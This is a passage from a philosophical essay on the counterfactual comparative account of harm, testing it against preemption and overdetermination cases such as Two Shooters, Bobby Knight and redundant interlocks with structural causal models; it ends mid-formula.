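# Preemption and Overdetermination as Objections to Counterfactual Definitions of Harm

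## The counterfactual comparative account of harm

The counterfactual comparative account of harm (CCA) is a theory in moral philosophy of what it takes for an event to harm someone. It compares how well a person's life goes with the event and how well it would have gone without it. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg name it as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm, along with the causal account, on which an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state.

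The best-known problem for CCA concerns acts that do obvious damage when another cause would have done the same or worse anyway. In preemption, one event does the damage and prevents the other from doing it, while in overdetermination both events occur and each is sufficient for the damage. In both cases the victim would have been no better off without the act, so the act does not count as a harm under CCA. In 2022, two groups of researchers writing formal definitions of harm for AI systems ran into the same problem, and both used causal models to try to solve it.

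The concept of harm matters in both ethics and law. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, mentions the Hippocratic injunction to do no harm, John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others justifies coercion, and tort law, which needs a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Yet the philosopher Ben Bradley, who rejects CCA, complained in 2012 that "almost nobody bothers to say what [harm] is".

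CCA is an attempt to say what it is in one sentence. Carlson (2018) gives a standard formulation, which covers events and actions alike and comes with a mirror definition of benefit:

- An event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred.
- An event benefits a person overall if and only if she would have been worse off, on balance, had it not occurred.

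A car swerves into a cyclist and breaks her leg. She spends two months in plaster, in pain, and misses a holiday. If the car had not swerved, she would have ridden home. If her well-being on some scale is 60 with the collision and would have been 100 without it, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the collision harms her. As *Explaining Harm* (Pitcovski, 2022) states the account, an event is harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off without it, so the size of the harm here is 40.

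Assigning these numbers requires some view of what makes a life go well, which CCA does not supply. *What Is Harming?* (2021) borrows two terms from the philosopher Victor Tadros to explain this. The "currency" of harm is the thing that a harmful act reduces, and its "measure" is the relation between the act and the reduction. CCA concerns only the measure, so people can adopt it whether they think well-being consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants.

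### Overall harm, pro tanto harm and wrongdoing

The words "on balance" matter in that definition because an event can be bad for a person in one respect but good for her overall. In an example from Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal that earns her a bonus. The injury is a pro tanto harm, meaning a harm in some respect, though she may be better off overall for having scored. Eggleston's example is a parent who uses moderate force on a child who resists a vaccination. *What it means for an event to harm* also states a pro tanto version of CCA, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off in some respect without it.

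Most of the argument about backup causes concerns overall harm, which writers on CCA often call simply "harm". Rabenberg (2015), however, thinks in *Harm* that the ordinary word refers to pro tanto harm. Someone who says "of course he harmed her" about a difficult case may therefore mean only that he harmed her pro tanto, and CCA's defenders have used this point.

An event can also be harmful without being wrong. Bradley observes that a boulder falling on a hiker harms her just as it would have if someone had pushed it. Justified self-defence harms the attacker. Rabenberg gives the example of a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. If a thief took the money, the billionaire has also been wronged, but the harm is the same because he is a thousand dollars poorer either way. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, suspects that people "moralize" harm, meaning that they call an act harmful more readily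 when they think it wrong or ill-intentioned. This suspicion is relevant to CCA because many of the cases brought against it involve assassins and thugs.

The size of a harm also need not match its moral importance. Hanna imagines Batman intending to give Robin a great deal of money and then changing his mind. If Batman would otherwise have handed it over, CCA implies that his change of mind harms Robin greatly, because the sum is large. CCA does not settle whether Batman had a strong moral reason to give the money. Matthew Hanser and Seana Shiffrin consider this a defect. Hanser wants a theory of harm to sort harms into types of differing moral significance, and Shiffrin wants it to explain why reasons not to harm seem stronger than reasons to benefit. Hanna replies that a theory of harm may be able to do these things only when combined with theories of well-being, desert and rights. This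 seems fair, though one drawback is that a harm with little moral weight is not quite what Mill or the Hippocratic writers had in mind.

### What would have happened otherwise

"She would have been better off" is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would have gone if something had been different. Hanna relies on the standard analysis of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), which uses possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have gone. The claim "if the event had not occurred, she would have been better off" is true if she is better off in the closest world in which the event does not occur, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. If several worlds tie for closest, she has to be better off in all of them. For the cyclist, the closest world has the same street and weather, but the car goes straight on. Worlds without cars are too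 different from the actual world to count, and so are worlds in which a stranger stops her at the lights and gives her a fortune.

The appeal to similarity leaves open whether the past may differ when we suppose that an event did not occur, and this choice affects the verdicts. Suppose that the car swerved because a storm had brought a branch down in the road, and that the same storm took tiles off the cyclist's roof. One might reason that if the car had not swerved, there must have been no branch, hence no storm and no damage to the roof. This is a backtracking counterfactual, one that runs from a later difference to an earlier one. Lewis held that we ordinarily keep the past as it was, change the event, and follow the consequences. On his reading, the storm still damages the roof, and the collision accounts only for the leg injury. He allowed exceptions in some contexts, and Hanna uses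 them in his defence of CCA.

When the event is someone's act, the closest world is also only one of several possible comparisons. In *Morality by Degrees*, the book Eggleston is answering, Alastair Norcross considers three readings of "if she had not acted so": the agent does nothing, the agent is not there at all, or things go as in the closest world. Imagine a nurse who gives a patient the weaker of two painkillers. On the first reading she benefits him, because if she had done nothing he would have had no painkiller. On the second she makes no difference, because if she had been off duty a colleague would have given him the same drug. On the third she harms him if, in the closest world where she does not give the weaker drug, she gives the stronger one. Norcross rejects all three readings and holds that the topic of conversation determines which alternative counts. Eggleston finds his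 objection to the closest-world reading convincing but disputes his case against the other two. Hanna keeps the closest-world reading, as does Klocksiem (2012) in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, who adds that context affects which world is closest. The backup cases cause the most difficulty for this reading.

### Why the account attracts defenders

The simplest reason to accept the counterfactual comparative account (CCA) is that harming someone seems to involve making a difference to her for the worse, an idea CCA takes at face value. Petersson treats this idea as one of the account's main motivations, in a passage that *Plural harm* cites.

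CCA improves on an older way to capture the same thought, which compares how well off the person is before and after the event. In a case of Norcross's, a patient has a terminal illness that causes more and more suffering, and a doctor gives a treatment that causes less suffering than the illness would. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, yet the doctor has plainly helped. CCA gets this right because the patient would have been even worse off without the treatment. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs her recovering child so that some of his symptoms become chronic. He is as well off afterwards as he was while ill, so she does not harm him on the before-and-after test. On CCA she does, because he would otherwise have recovered.

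CCA can also explain why death is bad for the person who dies. A painless killing causes the victim no pain and, on the usual view, puts her in no intrinsically bad state, so a theory that defines harm in terms of such states has trouble explaining what is bad about it. On CCA, the killing harms her because her life as a whole contains less good than it would have contained had she lived. If mostly misery lay ahead of her, her death does not harm her overall, though it may still harm her pro tanto by depriving her of a few happy hours.

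Pitcovski, who goes on to reject CCA, grants that it handles harms of deprivation such as this one well, while the causation-based account does not. This advantage does not hold against every causal account. *What Is Harming?* defends one on which the absence of something intrinsically good can itself be a harm, and Johansson and Risberg agree that several causal accounts can accommodate the harm of death. CCA is still simpler, since the comparison that handles the broken leg also handles death without an extra clause. *Bad Things* (Feit 2023) defends and extends CCA at book length.

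### Causal models and the but-for test

Talk of closest worlds is imprecise, and the hard cases require knowing exactly what depends on what. A structural causal model makes these dependencies explicit. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) presents a definition of harm intended for machine-learning systems. Its models must have no loops in the arrows from causes to effects, and each variable may also depend on a random "noise" term, which represents whatever the model leaves out. The cyclist example involves no chance worth modelling, so we can ignore the noise terms there.

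Let S be 1 if there is a storm and 0 if not, and C be 1 if the cyclist is on that stretch of road. Both take their values from outside the model. D is 1 if the car swerves, R is 1 if her roof loses tiles, L is 1 if her leg breaks, and W is her well-being. The equations are:

- D = S
- R = S
- L = D × C
- W = 100 − 40L − 10R

The value on the left of the equals sign depends on the values on the right, but not the reverse. When S = 1 and C = 1, the car swerves, the leg breaks, the tiles come off, and W is 50.

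To find out what would have happened without the swerve, we replace the equation for D with D = 0 and recalculate everything downstream. This is written do(D = 0). Richens and colleagues mark the resulting values with a subscript, so W with the subscript D = 0 is her well-being when D is set to 0 in this way.

| | S | C | D | R | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
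| do(D = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| do(C = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| do(S = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, the storm and the roof damage remain because setting D directly removes its dependence on S. This rules out backtracking, whereas someone who merely learned that the car had not swerved would infer that there had been no storm. The swerve makes the cyclist worse off by 40.

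So does her own presence on the road, according to the third row, and the storm leaves her 50 units worse off. CCA counts all three as harming her. Hanser objects that CCA multiplies harms, and his objection is one of the five on Klocksiem's list. It is less worrying than it sounds as long as the figures aren't added together, since the cyclist lost 50 units in all.

The table also shows how close CCA is to the but-for test used in law, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The swerve passes this test for the broken leg, because setting D to 0 makes L 0. CCA applies the same test to one outcome, the person's being no better off than she actually is. An event can therefore pass the but-for test for an injury and still do no overall harm. Without the goal, the footballer would not have twisted her ankle, but she would not have received her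 bonus either. Where chance is involved, the test takes a graded form that Richens and colleagues call the probability of necessity. This is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. A value of 0 means that the outcome would have occurred anyway.

In this model, D = 0 means that the car drove straight on. If the driver might instead have braked hard and skidded into the cyclist anyway, D needs a third value, and the modeller has to decide which alternative would have come about. The equations do not settle which comparison is right, but the modeller has to make the choice explicit. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a chosen default.

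### Two ways for a definition to fail

Bradley lists what a theory of harm should achieve, and Rabenberg accepts most of the list as guidelines. CCA easily does well on several of them. It applies to anything that can fare better or worse, including mice as well as people. It identifies something that all harms have in common, and it does not build wrongness into harm or presuppose a theory of well-being. The dispute is over what Bradley calls extensional adequacy, or fitting the data. An account should not imply that there is harm where there evidently is none, or fail to imply that there is harm where there evidently is some.

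The "if" in "if and only if" is false if a harmless event leaves someone worse off than she would have been without it, and the "only if" is false if an event harms someone without leaving her worse off in this way.

Critics claim to have found counterexamples of both kinds. The first kind includes the omission problem, which is that CCA counts mere failures to benefit, like Batman's change of mind, as harms. Johansson and Risberg add a stranger case. Robin is in intense pain, and a being that is omniscient by nature believes that he is. If the being had not formed this belief, that would have been because Robin was not in pain, so CCA implies that the belief harms him. The example needs a backtracking counterfactual, but the being's nature seems to justify one here.

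Hanna defends the account by accepting that Batman's change of mind may harm Robin but denying that the harm need matter much. This defense doesn't help when a backup cause would have left the victim just as badly off. Setting the damaging event to 0 then leaves W unchanged, so on this account there is no overall harm to weigh.

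## The cases where a backup cause removes the harm

The plainest case of this kind comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). X and Y both shoot the narrator, and either shot alone would have killed him. The version in *Plural harm*, which goes by the name Two Shooters, has a third person as its victim, and the two fire at the same moment and independently of each other. Let A be 1 if the first assassin fires, B be 1 if the second does, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

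- D = A or B
- W = 100 − 60D

"A or B" equals 1 when at least one of A and B is 1. W measures how well the victim's whole life goes, and is 100 if he lives on and 40 if he dies now.

| | A | B | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things were | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| do(B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Removing either shot alone leaves W at 40, so CCA implies that neither assassin harms the victim. Neither shot is a but-for cause of his death, either. W rises only when both shots are removed, as in the last row, but CCA applies to one event at a time, so that row doesn't change what it implies.

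Parfit reaches the same verdict from his own comparative principle, that an act harms someone if its consequence is that someone is harmed more. He concedes that this principle revises the ordinary use of "harm". He also thinks it absurd to conclude that X and Y do nothing wrong, and he attributes the wrongness to what they do together.

CCA's verdict depends on whether the two assassins act independently. Suppose the second fires only because he sees the first shoot, so that B = A. Removing the first shot now removes both, so W rises to 100 and CCA implies that the first assassin harms the victim by 60. It implies that the second still does no harm, because the first bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

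Parfit has a pair of poisoning cases that differ in this way. In one, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes, and before it takes effect Y kills the victim painlessly. The victim dies if either acts (D = X or Y), but suffers the pain only if X acts and Y does not, so P = X × (1 − Y). If the pain lowers W by 10 and we ignore the few lost minutes, W = 100 − 60D − 10P. In fact, W is 40. It would have been 30 without Y's act and 40 without X's. CCA therefore implies that X does no harm and that Y, who killed the man, benefits him by 10. Parfit agrees that Y does not harm the victim, since being spared the painful death outweighs losing a few minutes of life, though he admits that this may seem absurd.

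In the other case, Y kills the victim painlessly as a side effect of saving someone else's life, and does so because he knows the victim is about to die painfully from the poison. Now Y = X, so without the poison there would have been no killing either. X therefore harms the victim by 60 and is, in Parfit's words, "the real murderer". In both cases the victim drinks poison and then dies painlessly, but CCA attributes a harm of 0 to the poisoner in one and 60 in the other, because the cases differ in what Y would have done without the poison.

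### The heart attack and the cannonball

Bradley's best-known example involves no wrongdoing. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let H be 1 if he has the heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits. Then D = H or C, which is the equation for Two Shooters with the letters changed. As in that case, CCA implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman, because he would have died anyway without it. As Hanna quotes him, Bradley objects that the cannonball "does not seem relevant" to whether the heart attack was harmful.

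Although the two cases share an equation, the assassins' case is one of overdetermination and Batman's is one of preemption. The two bullets have an equal claim to have killed the assassins' victim, whereas Batman's heart attack killed him and the cannonball hit a corpse. To record this difference, we need another variable, V, for whether the cannonball kills him, with V = C × (1 − H) and D = H or V. CCA's verdict depends only on W, so adding V does not change it. Removing either event alone would not have made Batman better off, so the harm of each is 0. That seems right for the cannonball but wrong for the heart attack.

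Suppose the pain of the heart attack reduces Batman's well-being by p, and the pain of death by cannonball would have reduced it by q. His actual well-being is then 40 − p, and it would otherwise have been 40 − q, so the heart attack harms him by p − q. Hanna, who defends the verdict in this case, likewise holds that a heart attack that hurts more than the cannonball would have is harmful overall, and that one that hurts less may even be beneficial. Either way, the loss of the rest of Batman's life does not affect the result.

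On CCA, the heart attack does Batman almost no harm because the cannonball would have killed him a millisecond later. If the cannonball had been due a year later, the heart attack would have deprived him of a year of life on CCA, which is a sensible verdict on a killing that preempts a fatal disease. The harm shrinks as the gap gets shorter. A defender can therefore present the verdict on Batman as the far end of a scale whose other points nobody disputes. But at that end, a man has lost decades of life to a heart attack, and the harm is measured as a millisecond's worth.

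### The coach who could have done worse

The case defenders of CCA find hardest comes from Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005). Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach famous for his temper, chokes a philosopher called Phil who has offended him. If Knight had not applied what he learned in anger-management classes, he would have dismembered Phil instead.

Let R be 1 if Knight is in a rage, K be 1 if he chokes Phil, and M be 1 if he dismembers him. With made-up figures for the injuries:

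- M = R × (1 − K)
- W = 100 − 10K − 70M

Knight actually choked Phil, and W is 90. If K is set to 0 and the rage stays as it was, M becomes 1 and W falls to 30. CCA defines benefit as the mirror image of harm, so it implies that choking Phil benefited him by 60. It also implies that the rage harmed him by 10, because without the rage W would have been 100.

Bradley finds this hard to reconcile with how we ordinarily attribute harm. On CCA, he says, a man can make his violent acts beneficial by turning into a "rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise have done something far worse. Eggleston points out that the more malevolent someone is, the worse the act he would otherwise have done, and so the more easily any given cruel act of his counts as a benefit. Kindness has the opposite effect, so if a generous woman gives a friend £100 when she would otherwise have given him £200, CCA implies that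 her gift harms him.

In other writers' cases, the backup cause is a second person. In Rabenberg's, Jim breaks the narrator's arm, and if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The equations are like Knight's. If a broken arm costs 10 units and a missing one costs 40, W is 90 and would otherwise have been 60, so CCA implies that Jim benefits his victim by 30. Rabenberg calls it absurd to deny that Jim harms him, although he accepts that the victim should be somewhat glad that his arm was only broken. He also uses the case against the pro tanto version of CCA, because the victim is no worse off in any respect than he would have been with Joe. Switching from overall to pro tanto harm therefore doesn't help if the comparison stays the same.

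Of the three ways these cases vary, only the severity of the backup affects CCA's verdict. On CCA, if the backup would have been equally bad, the act does no harm. If the backup would have been worse, the act is a benefit, and if it would have been milder, the harm is reduced but not removed. For example, someone who breaks a man's leg when a second attacker would otherwise have pushed him over still harms him, though slightly less than if there had been no second attacker.

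The counterfactual comparison gives the same result whether or not the backup actually happens. The second shot is fired in Two Shooters and the cannonball lands, whereas Knight never dismembers Phil and Joe never touches the arm. But this difference limits what a defender can say. A defender can attribute the death in Two Shooters to both shots together, but nothing happens to Phil besides the choking that could be jointly responsible for the harm.

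The source of the backup doesn't affect CCA's calculation either, though Hanna thinks it should matter to a theory of harm. He accepts CCA's verdict when nature or another person would otherwise have caused the damage, so he accepts it for Batman and for Jim. He regards Norcross's case as a serious problem for CCA, provided that Knight acts freely and could have refrained from hurting Phil. The distinction is understandable, because the worse alternative for Jim's victim came from Joe, whereas Knight saves Phil only from what Knight himself would have done.

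### Two interlocks

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. For example, a factory press might have two electrical interlocks, either of which would stop it whenever a hand is inside. Saboteurs disable both, and the press crushes a worker's hand when she reaches in, reducing her well-being from 100 to 60. CCA's implications for the saboteurs depend on how they divided the sabotage.

Suppose first that Ana disabled one interlock and Ben the other. The accident needed both of them, so with A for Ana's act and B for Ben's, the accident equals A × B. Setting either to 0 leaves one interlock working and the hand unhurt. Ana and Ben are each a but-for cause, and CCA implies that each harms the worker by 40. (We can't add these together, for the same reason as with the storm and the swerve.)

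Now suppose that Ana and Ben each disabled both interlocks at the same moment, Ana by cutting the wires at the press and Ben by switching the interlocks off from the control room. The accident now equals A or B. Either person's action would have been enough to cause the accident without the other's, so CCA implies that neither of them harms the worker.

So if two people each disable one interlock, both count as harming the worker, but if each disables both, neither does. The results are just as strange when one person disables more than the other. If Ana disables both interlocks and Ben disables only the second, the accident depends on Ana alone, and CCA attributes a harm of 40 to her and none to Ben. If Ben also disables the first, the harm attributed to Ana falls to 0, even though her act and the worker's injury are the same.

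The preemption version needs only one saboteur. Ana disables both interlocks two seconds before noon, and one second later the factory loses power. The power cut would have disabled both interlocks anyway, while the press kept running on the air left in its tank. If U stands for the power cut, the accident equals A or U. The worker would have lost the use of her hand even without Ana's act, so CCA implies that Ana did not harm her. Under CCA, whether Ana harmed the worker therefore depends on whether the power failed.

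All of these equations include redundancy, either in the protection or in the sabotage. When the protection is redundant and each saboteur removes part of it, the equation multiplies their acts, so each act is necessary for the harm. When the sabotage is redundant, the equation joins the acts with "or", so no single act is necessary.

### Lewis on causes that fail the but-for test

Philosophers of causation were already familiar with preemption. In "Causation" (1973), David Lewis began with counterfactual dependence, which is the but-for test stated in terms of events. He held that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation, but that causation doesn't require it, because of cases of preemption.

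A variant of the assassins shows how his argument works. This time the second man is a reserve who will fire only if the first does not pull the trigger. Let F be 1 if the first man's bullet is in the air:

- F = A
- B = 1 − A
- D = F or B

The first assassin fires, the reserve holds his fire, and the victim dies. If the first assassin had not fired, the reserve would have, and the victim would have died anyway. The death therefore does not depend on the first shot, even though that shot plainly killed him. Lewis's solution was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence connects them, even when the last event does not depend on the first. Here the bullet's flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the flight. Lewis's counterfactuals don't backtrack, so if the bullet had not been in flight, the first assassin would still have fired, the reserve would still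 have held his fire, and the victim would have lived.

CCA has no counterpart to this second step. Applied to the same equations, including W = 100 − 60D, it implies that the bullet's flight harms the victim by 60 but that firing the bullet does not harm him. Anyone who accepts this has to explain how firing a deadly bullet can be harmless.

Lewis's chains work for the reserve assassin because the first shot stops the backup before the bullet lands. They don't settle the case of Batman's heart attack, because the cannonball is already on its way and would have killed him a moment later, so removing any link between the heart attack and his death would not have saved him. Lewis later called this late preemption and revised his theory more than once to deal with it. In 1973 he set symmetrical overdetermination aside because he had no firm opinion about whether each of the two events is a cause.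 His uncertainty is a reason for caution about Two Shooters. Many writers on harm find it obvious that each assassin harms the victim, but this is less obvious than that the heart attack harms Batman.

Describing the effect more exactly might save the but-for test. The death by heart attack at noon is arguably a different death from one by cannonball a millisecond later, and the first would not have happened without the heart attack. Lewis resisted this move because it counts too many things as causes, including anything that slightly alters the time or manner of a death. It doesn't help CCA either, because however finely we describe the death, Batman's well-being without the heart attack is still 40, minus whatever he would have lost through the pain of the cannonball.

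### The golf clubs

In all the backup cases, CCA seems to find too little harm. Bradley's other main example is meant to show it finding too much. Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. If Robin's well-being is 60 without the clubs and 70 with them, Batman's change of mind leaves Robin 10 units worse off than he would have been, so CCA implies that it harms him. Bradley thinks that Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin, and that this is not a way of harming him.

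Hanna argues that the implication is narrower than it looks. CCA concerns events, and things that don't happen are not obviously events. Batman also fails to give Robin the Batmobile, but it doesn't follow that there is an event, his not giving it, that harms Robin. Even if Batman considers giving Robin the car and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he dithers or never thinks of it, and Robin still doesn't get the car. The golf clubs are different because Batman had already decided to give them to Robin.

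Klocksiem offers a further defence with a similar case, in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. As Hanna reads him, Archie's change of mind suggests that his intention was never very stable, so in the closest world where he doesn't change his mind then, Jughead probably still doesn't get the hat. Hanna accepts this if Archie's reasons were selfish. But if Archie kept the hat because a pretentious fashion critic mocked it and he came to worry that Jughead wouldn't like it, in the closest world he may well ignore the critic and give Jughead the hat. CCA would then imply that keeping the hat harms Jughead.

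Hanna thinks this is the right result. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and does so only through Batman's change of mind. If the change of mind does not harm Robin, it is hard to see how the Joker does. Hanna adds that the harm is very small. His argument assumes that the Joker harms Robin, and some readers will not share that assumption when only a set of golf clubs is at stake.

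Hanna notes that if the Joker would have kept Robin from getting the clubs whatever Batman decided, CCA no longer implies that Batman's change of mind harms Robin.

The golf clubs case matters to the backup cases because fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. If Knight harms Phil because he had some option that would have left Phil better off, then almost everything Batman does harms Robin, since at nearly any moment he could be giving Robin his car, his money or his house instead. It also harms everyone else he could be helping. A repair aimed at the golf clubs case doesn't help to show that the assassins' victim is harmed. Hanna mentions the option of counting an event as a harm only if it leaves someone worse off by at least a certain amount. Keeping the clubs would then not harm Robin, though keeping a large enough sum of money still would. But in Two Shooters the difference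 is 0, so no threshold can make it a harm.

De Villiers-Botha (2018), replying to Hanna in another article titled *Harm*, traces both problems to a single cause. She argues that we rely on unstated views about well-being when we judge whether someone has been harmed, and that CCA leaves no room for these views because it claims to be neutral between theories of well-being. She thinks it isn't actually neutral. Her diagnosis fits the golf clubs case well, since whether Robin loses anything that matters depends on what well-being is. It fits Two Shooters less well, because the victim would have died even if one assassin had held his fire, whatever his well-being consisted in.

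The table below gives CCA's verdict on each case, with the illustrative figures used above.

| Case | Backup | Equation | W as things were | W without the event | CCA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters | The other shot, which occurs | D = A or B | 40 | 40 for either shot | Neither shot harms |
| Poison, then an unrelated killing | Each act backs up the other; both occur | D = X or Y | 40 | 40 without X, 30 without Y | X does not harm; Y benefits |
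| Poison, then a killing because of it | For Y's act, the poison | D = X or Y, Y = X | 40 | 100 without X, 30 without Y | X harms; Y benefits |
| Heart attack and cannonball | The cannonball, which hits a dead body | D = H or V, V = C × (1 − H) | 40 − p | 40 − q | The heart attack harms only if it is more painful |
| Broken arm | Another person's worse act, which never occurs | Joe's act = 1 − Jim's act | 90 | 60 | Jim's act benefits |
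| Bobby Knight | The same person's worse act, which never occurs | M = R × (1 − K) | 90 | 30 | The choking benefits |
| Reserve assassin | The reserve's shot, which never occurs | F = A, B = 1 − A, D = F or B | 40 | 40 without the shot, 100 without the bullet's flight | The shot does not harm; the flight does |
| Interlocks, one each | None | Accident = A × B | 60 | 100 for either act | Both harm |
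| Interlocks, both each | The other saboteur's act, which occurs | Accident = A or B | 60 | 60 for either act | Neither harms |
| Interlocks and power cut | The power cut, which occurs too late to matter | Accident = A or U | 60 | 60 | Ana's act does not harm |
| Golf clubs | None | G = 1 − N | 60 | 70 | The change of mind harms Robin |

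## Accepting that no single act harms

Some philosophers think CCA is right about cases like Bobby Knight's. David Boonin, who discussed Knight in 2014, agrees that choking Phil does not harm him. He argues from a much milder case, in which your parking meter has expired and a police officer is about to write you a $25 ticket. The officer decides to give you a break, takes four quarters from your unlocked car and feeds the meter with them. If he had not done this, he would certainly have written the ticket. Boonin finds it plausible that taking the coins does not harm you, because you lose $1 instead of $25. CCA counts the officer's act as a benefit worth $24.

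Knight's act has the same structure, since he chokes Phil instead of dismembering him. Boonin argues that if the worse alternative makes the officer's act harmless, it makes Knight's act harmless too.

Feit compares Knight to someone who tortures a man to prevent a third person from torturing him more severely. He thinks we can accept that the milder torture does not harm the man overall, so we can say the same about the choking. But he doesn't think CCA is enough by itself. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, quotes him calling its results in preemption cases "disastrous". Feit accepts that the choking is harmless only because he adds a theory on which several events harm Phil together.

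Hanna rejects CCA's verdict on a Knight who acts freely but accepts it when the Knight does not act freely. In Hanna's example, you have made the narrator angry and he is turning into the Hulk, the comic-book character who smashes things when he loses control. He can protect you only by locking you in a basement, and he roughs you up on the way because you resist. CCA implies that he benefits you, which seems correct.

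### Whether Knight could have left Phil alone

Johansson and Risberg replied in 2019 that these comparisons work only if the agent had no better option. Using the earlier figures for Phil's well-being, Knight's options might be these:

| Option | Phil's well-being | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choke Phil | 90 | What Knight does |
| Dismember Phil | 30 | What he would have done otherwise |
| Leave Phil alone | 100 | What he could have done, but would not have |

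CCA compares the first two rows. If there is no third row, the choking is a necessary evil, and Johansson and Risberg grant that it may then be only a pro tanto harm. But the story doesn't rule out the third row. Knight may be able to leave Phil alone, though in his rage he would find that slightly harder than dismembering him. Johansson and Risberg think it very implausible that the choking does no overall harm in that case.

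They change the other examples in the same way. Suppose the officer could have walked away but would not have, because he thinks that would let you off too easily. They say that taking your coins then does harm you, even if he is allowed to take them and you deserve it. Likewise, a torturer harms his victim if he could have saved him from being tortured at all, whatever the third person would have done.

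This is a good answer to the argument from analogy. CCA gives the same verdict, a benefit of 60, whether or not Knight could have left Phil alone, but the ticket case supports that verdict only if Knight could not have done so.

It is less clear that the stipulation settles whether the officer harms you. Some people will still feel that an officer who takes $1 when he would otherwise have fined you $25 has done you a favour, even if he could have walked away. One explanation is that you owed money for the parking. A mugger who takes $1 when he would otherwise have taken $25 does seem to harm you. Perhaps that is only because he is stealing, which would fit Hanna's suspicion that people moralize harm. Either way, our reactions to the two cases seem to depend partly on who is entitled to the money, which makes both reactions shaky evidence about harm.

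The stipulation also makes whether Knight harmed Phil depend on what Knight was able to do, as Hanna acknowledges. He assumes that people who act freely could have acted otherwise, and he says that if this assumption is false, CCA is right about Knight after all. So two people who agree about everything that happened to Phil, and about what would have happened otherwise, could still disagree about whether Knight harmed him, because they disagree about free will. This is odd, given that Phil's injuries in Norcross's original version include a partly crushed windpipe and permanent damage to the voicebox.

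Johansson and Risberg don't define harm by what the agent could have done, however, since almost everything Batman does would then harm Robin. The stipulation blocks an excuse for Knight, but it doesn't explain why we should compare Phil's situation with being left alone rather than with being given a fortune.

It also doesn't cover every backup case. In Two Shooters, neither assassin had an option that would have left the victim better off, unless he could also have stopped the other shot. Batman's heart attack is not an act, so no agent had options to compare.

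### Harming as making a difference

Petersson's 2018 defence of CCA offers a more general argument for those cases. According to *Plural harm*, he argues that harming someone essentially involves making a difference to her for the worse. Neither assassin's shot makes such a difference, so neither harms the victim. Petersson concludes that CCA needs no modification. He also opposes extending it to groups of events, because he thinks this would conflict with the idea that made CCA attractive.

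A concession by Bradley supports this view. Hanna reports that Bradley thinks that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably wouldn't care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, and shouldn't. If harm is something we have self-interested reasons to avoid, it is hard to see what such reason Batman has to avoid the heart attack by itself.

Phil's position is different. Immerman imagines Knight telling Phil that he has nothing to complain about, since he would otherwise have lost his arms. Phil replies that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him in peace. This preference makes sense, and Knight could have acted on it. Whether the choking made a difference depends on what we compare it with, and Petersson's premise doesn't specify the comparison. The omission doesn't matter in Two Shooters, because the victim fares equally badly whichever option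 a single assassin takes. It matters a great deal in Knight's case, so the argument from difference-making is much weaker there.

*Plural harm* disputes the premise that no single act harms in these cases. It proposes that to harm someone is to affect her well-being negatively, and that no purely counterfactual analysis captures this. Knight's choking of Phil plainly has a negative effect on him. Much of the disagreement with Petersson is therefore about whether an act can affect someone's well-being without making a difference to it.

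Someone who accepts CCA's verdict on the assassins can still say that something harmed the victim. In the model of Two Shooters, setting D to 0 raises W from 40 to 100, so CCA implies that his death harms him by 60, although neither shot does. Similarly, Phil would have been better off if Knight had choked him and his windpipe had somehow survived, so the injury harms him even though the act that produced it does not. This makes the position less absurd than it first sounds, but its defenders still have to explain what is wrong with an act that harms nobody but brings about a harmful event.

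Appealing to pro tanto harm is another way to soften the verdict that no single act harms. Hanna starts from Bradley's list, on which an event is a pro tanto harm if it is intrinsically bad for someone, brings about something intrinsically bad for her, or prevents something intrinsically good for her. A painful heart attack qualifies because of the pain, whatever the cannonball would have done. But when two simultaneous shots kill a man instantly and painlessly, each shot may not meet any of these conditions, since the other alone would have deprived him of the same goods. Hanna therefore adds that an event can be a pro tanto harm by belonging to a group of events that together meet one of the conditions. So in painless cases this defence also needs some account of joint harm.

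### Reasons against an act that harms nobody

We usually think that if an act would harm someone, this is a reason not to do it. If choking Phil benefits him, that reason disappears, and there even seems to be a reason to choke him. A defender of CCA can reply that Knight still has a reason to leave Phil alone, whatever we call the choking, because leaving him alone would give him 100 and choking him gives him 90. Norcross thinks of harm in roughly this way. On Carlson's (2018) reading in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Norcross takes facts about harm to be just facts about the relative values of the outcomes of different actions, which a consequentialist can weigh without using the word "harm".

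But CCA's figures for harm can point in the wrong direction. Write W(a) for a person's well-being if someone does a, and W(not-a) for what it would have been, judged from that situation, if he had not. The harm of a is then

h(a) = W(not-a) − W(a)

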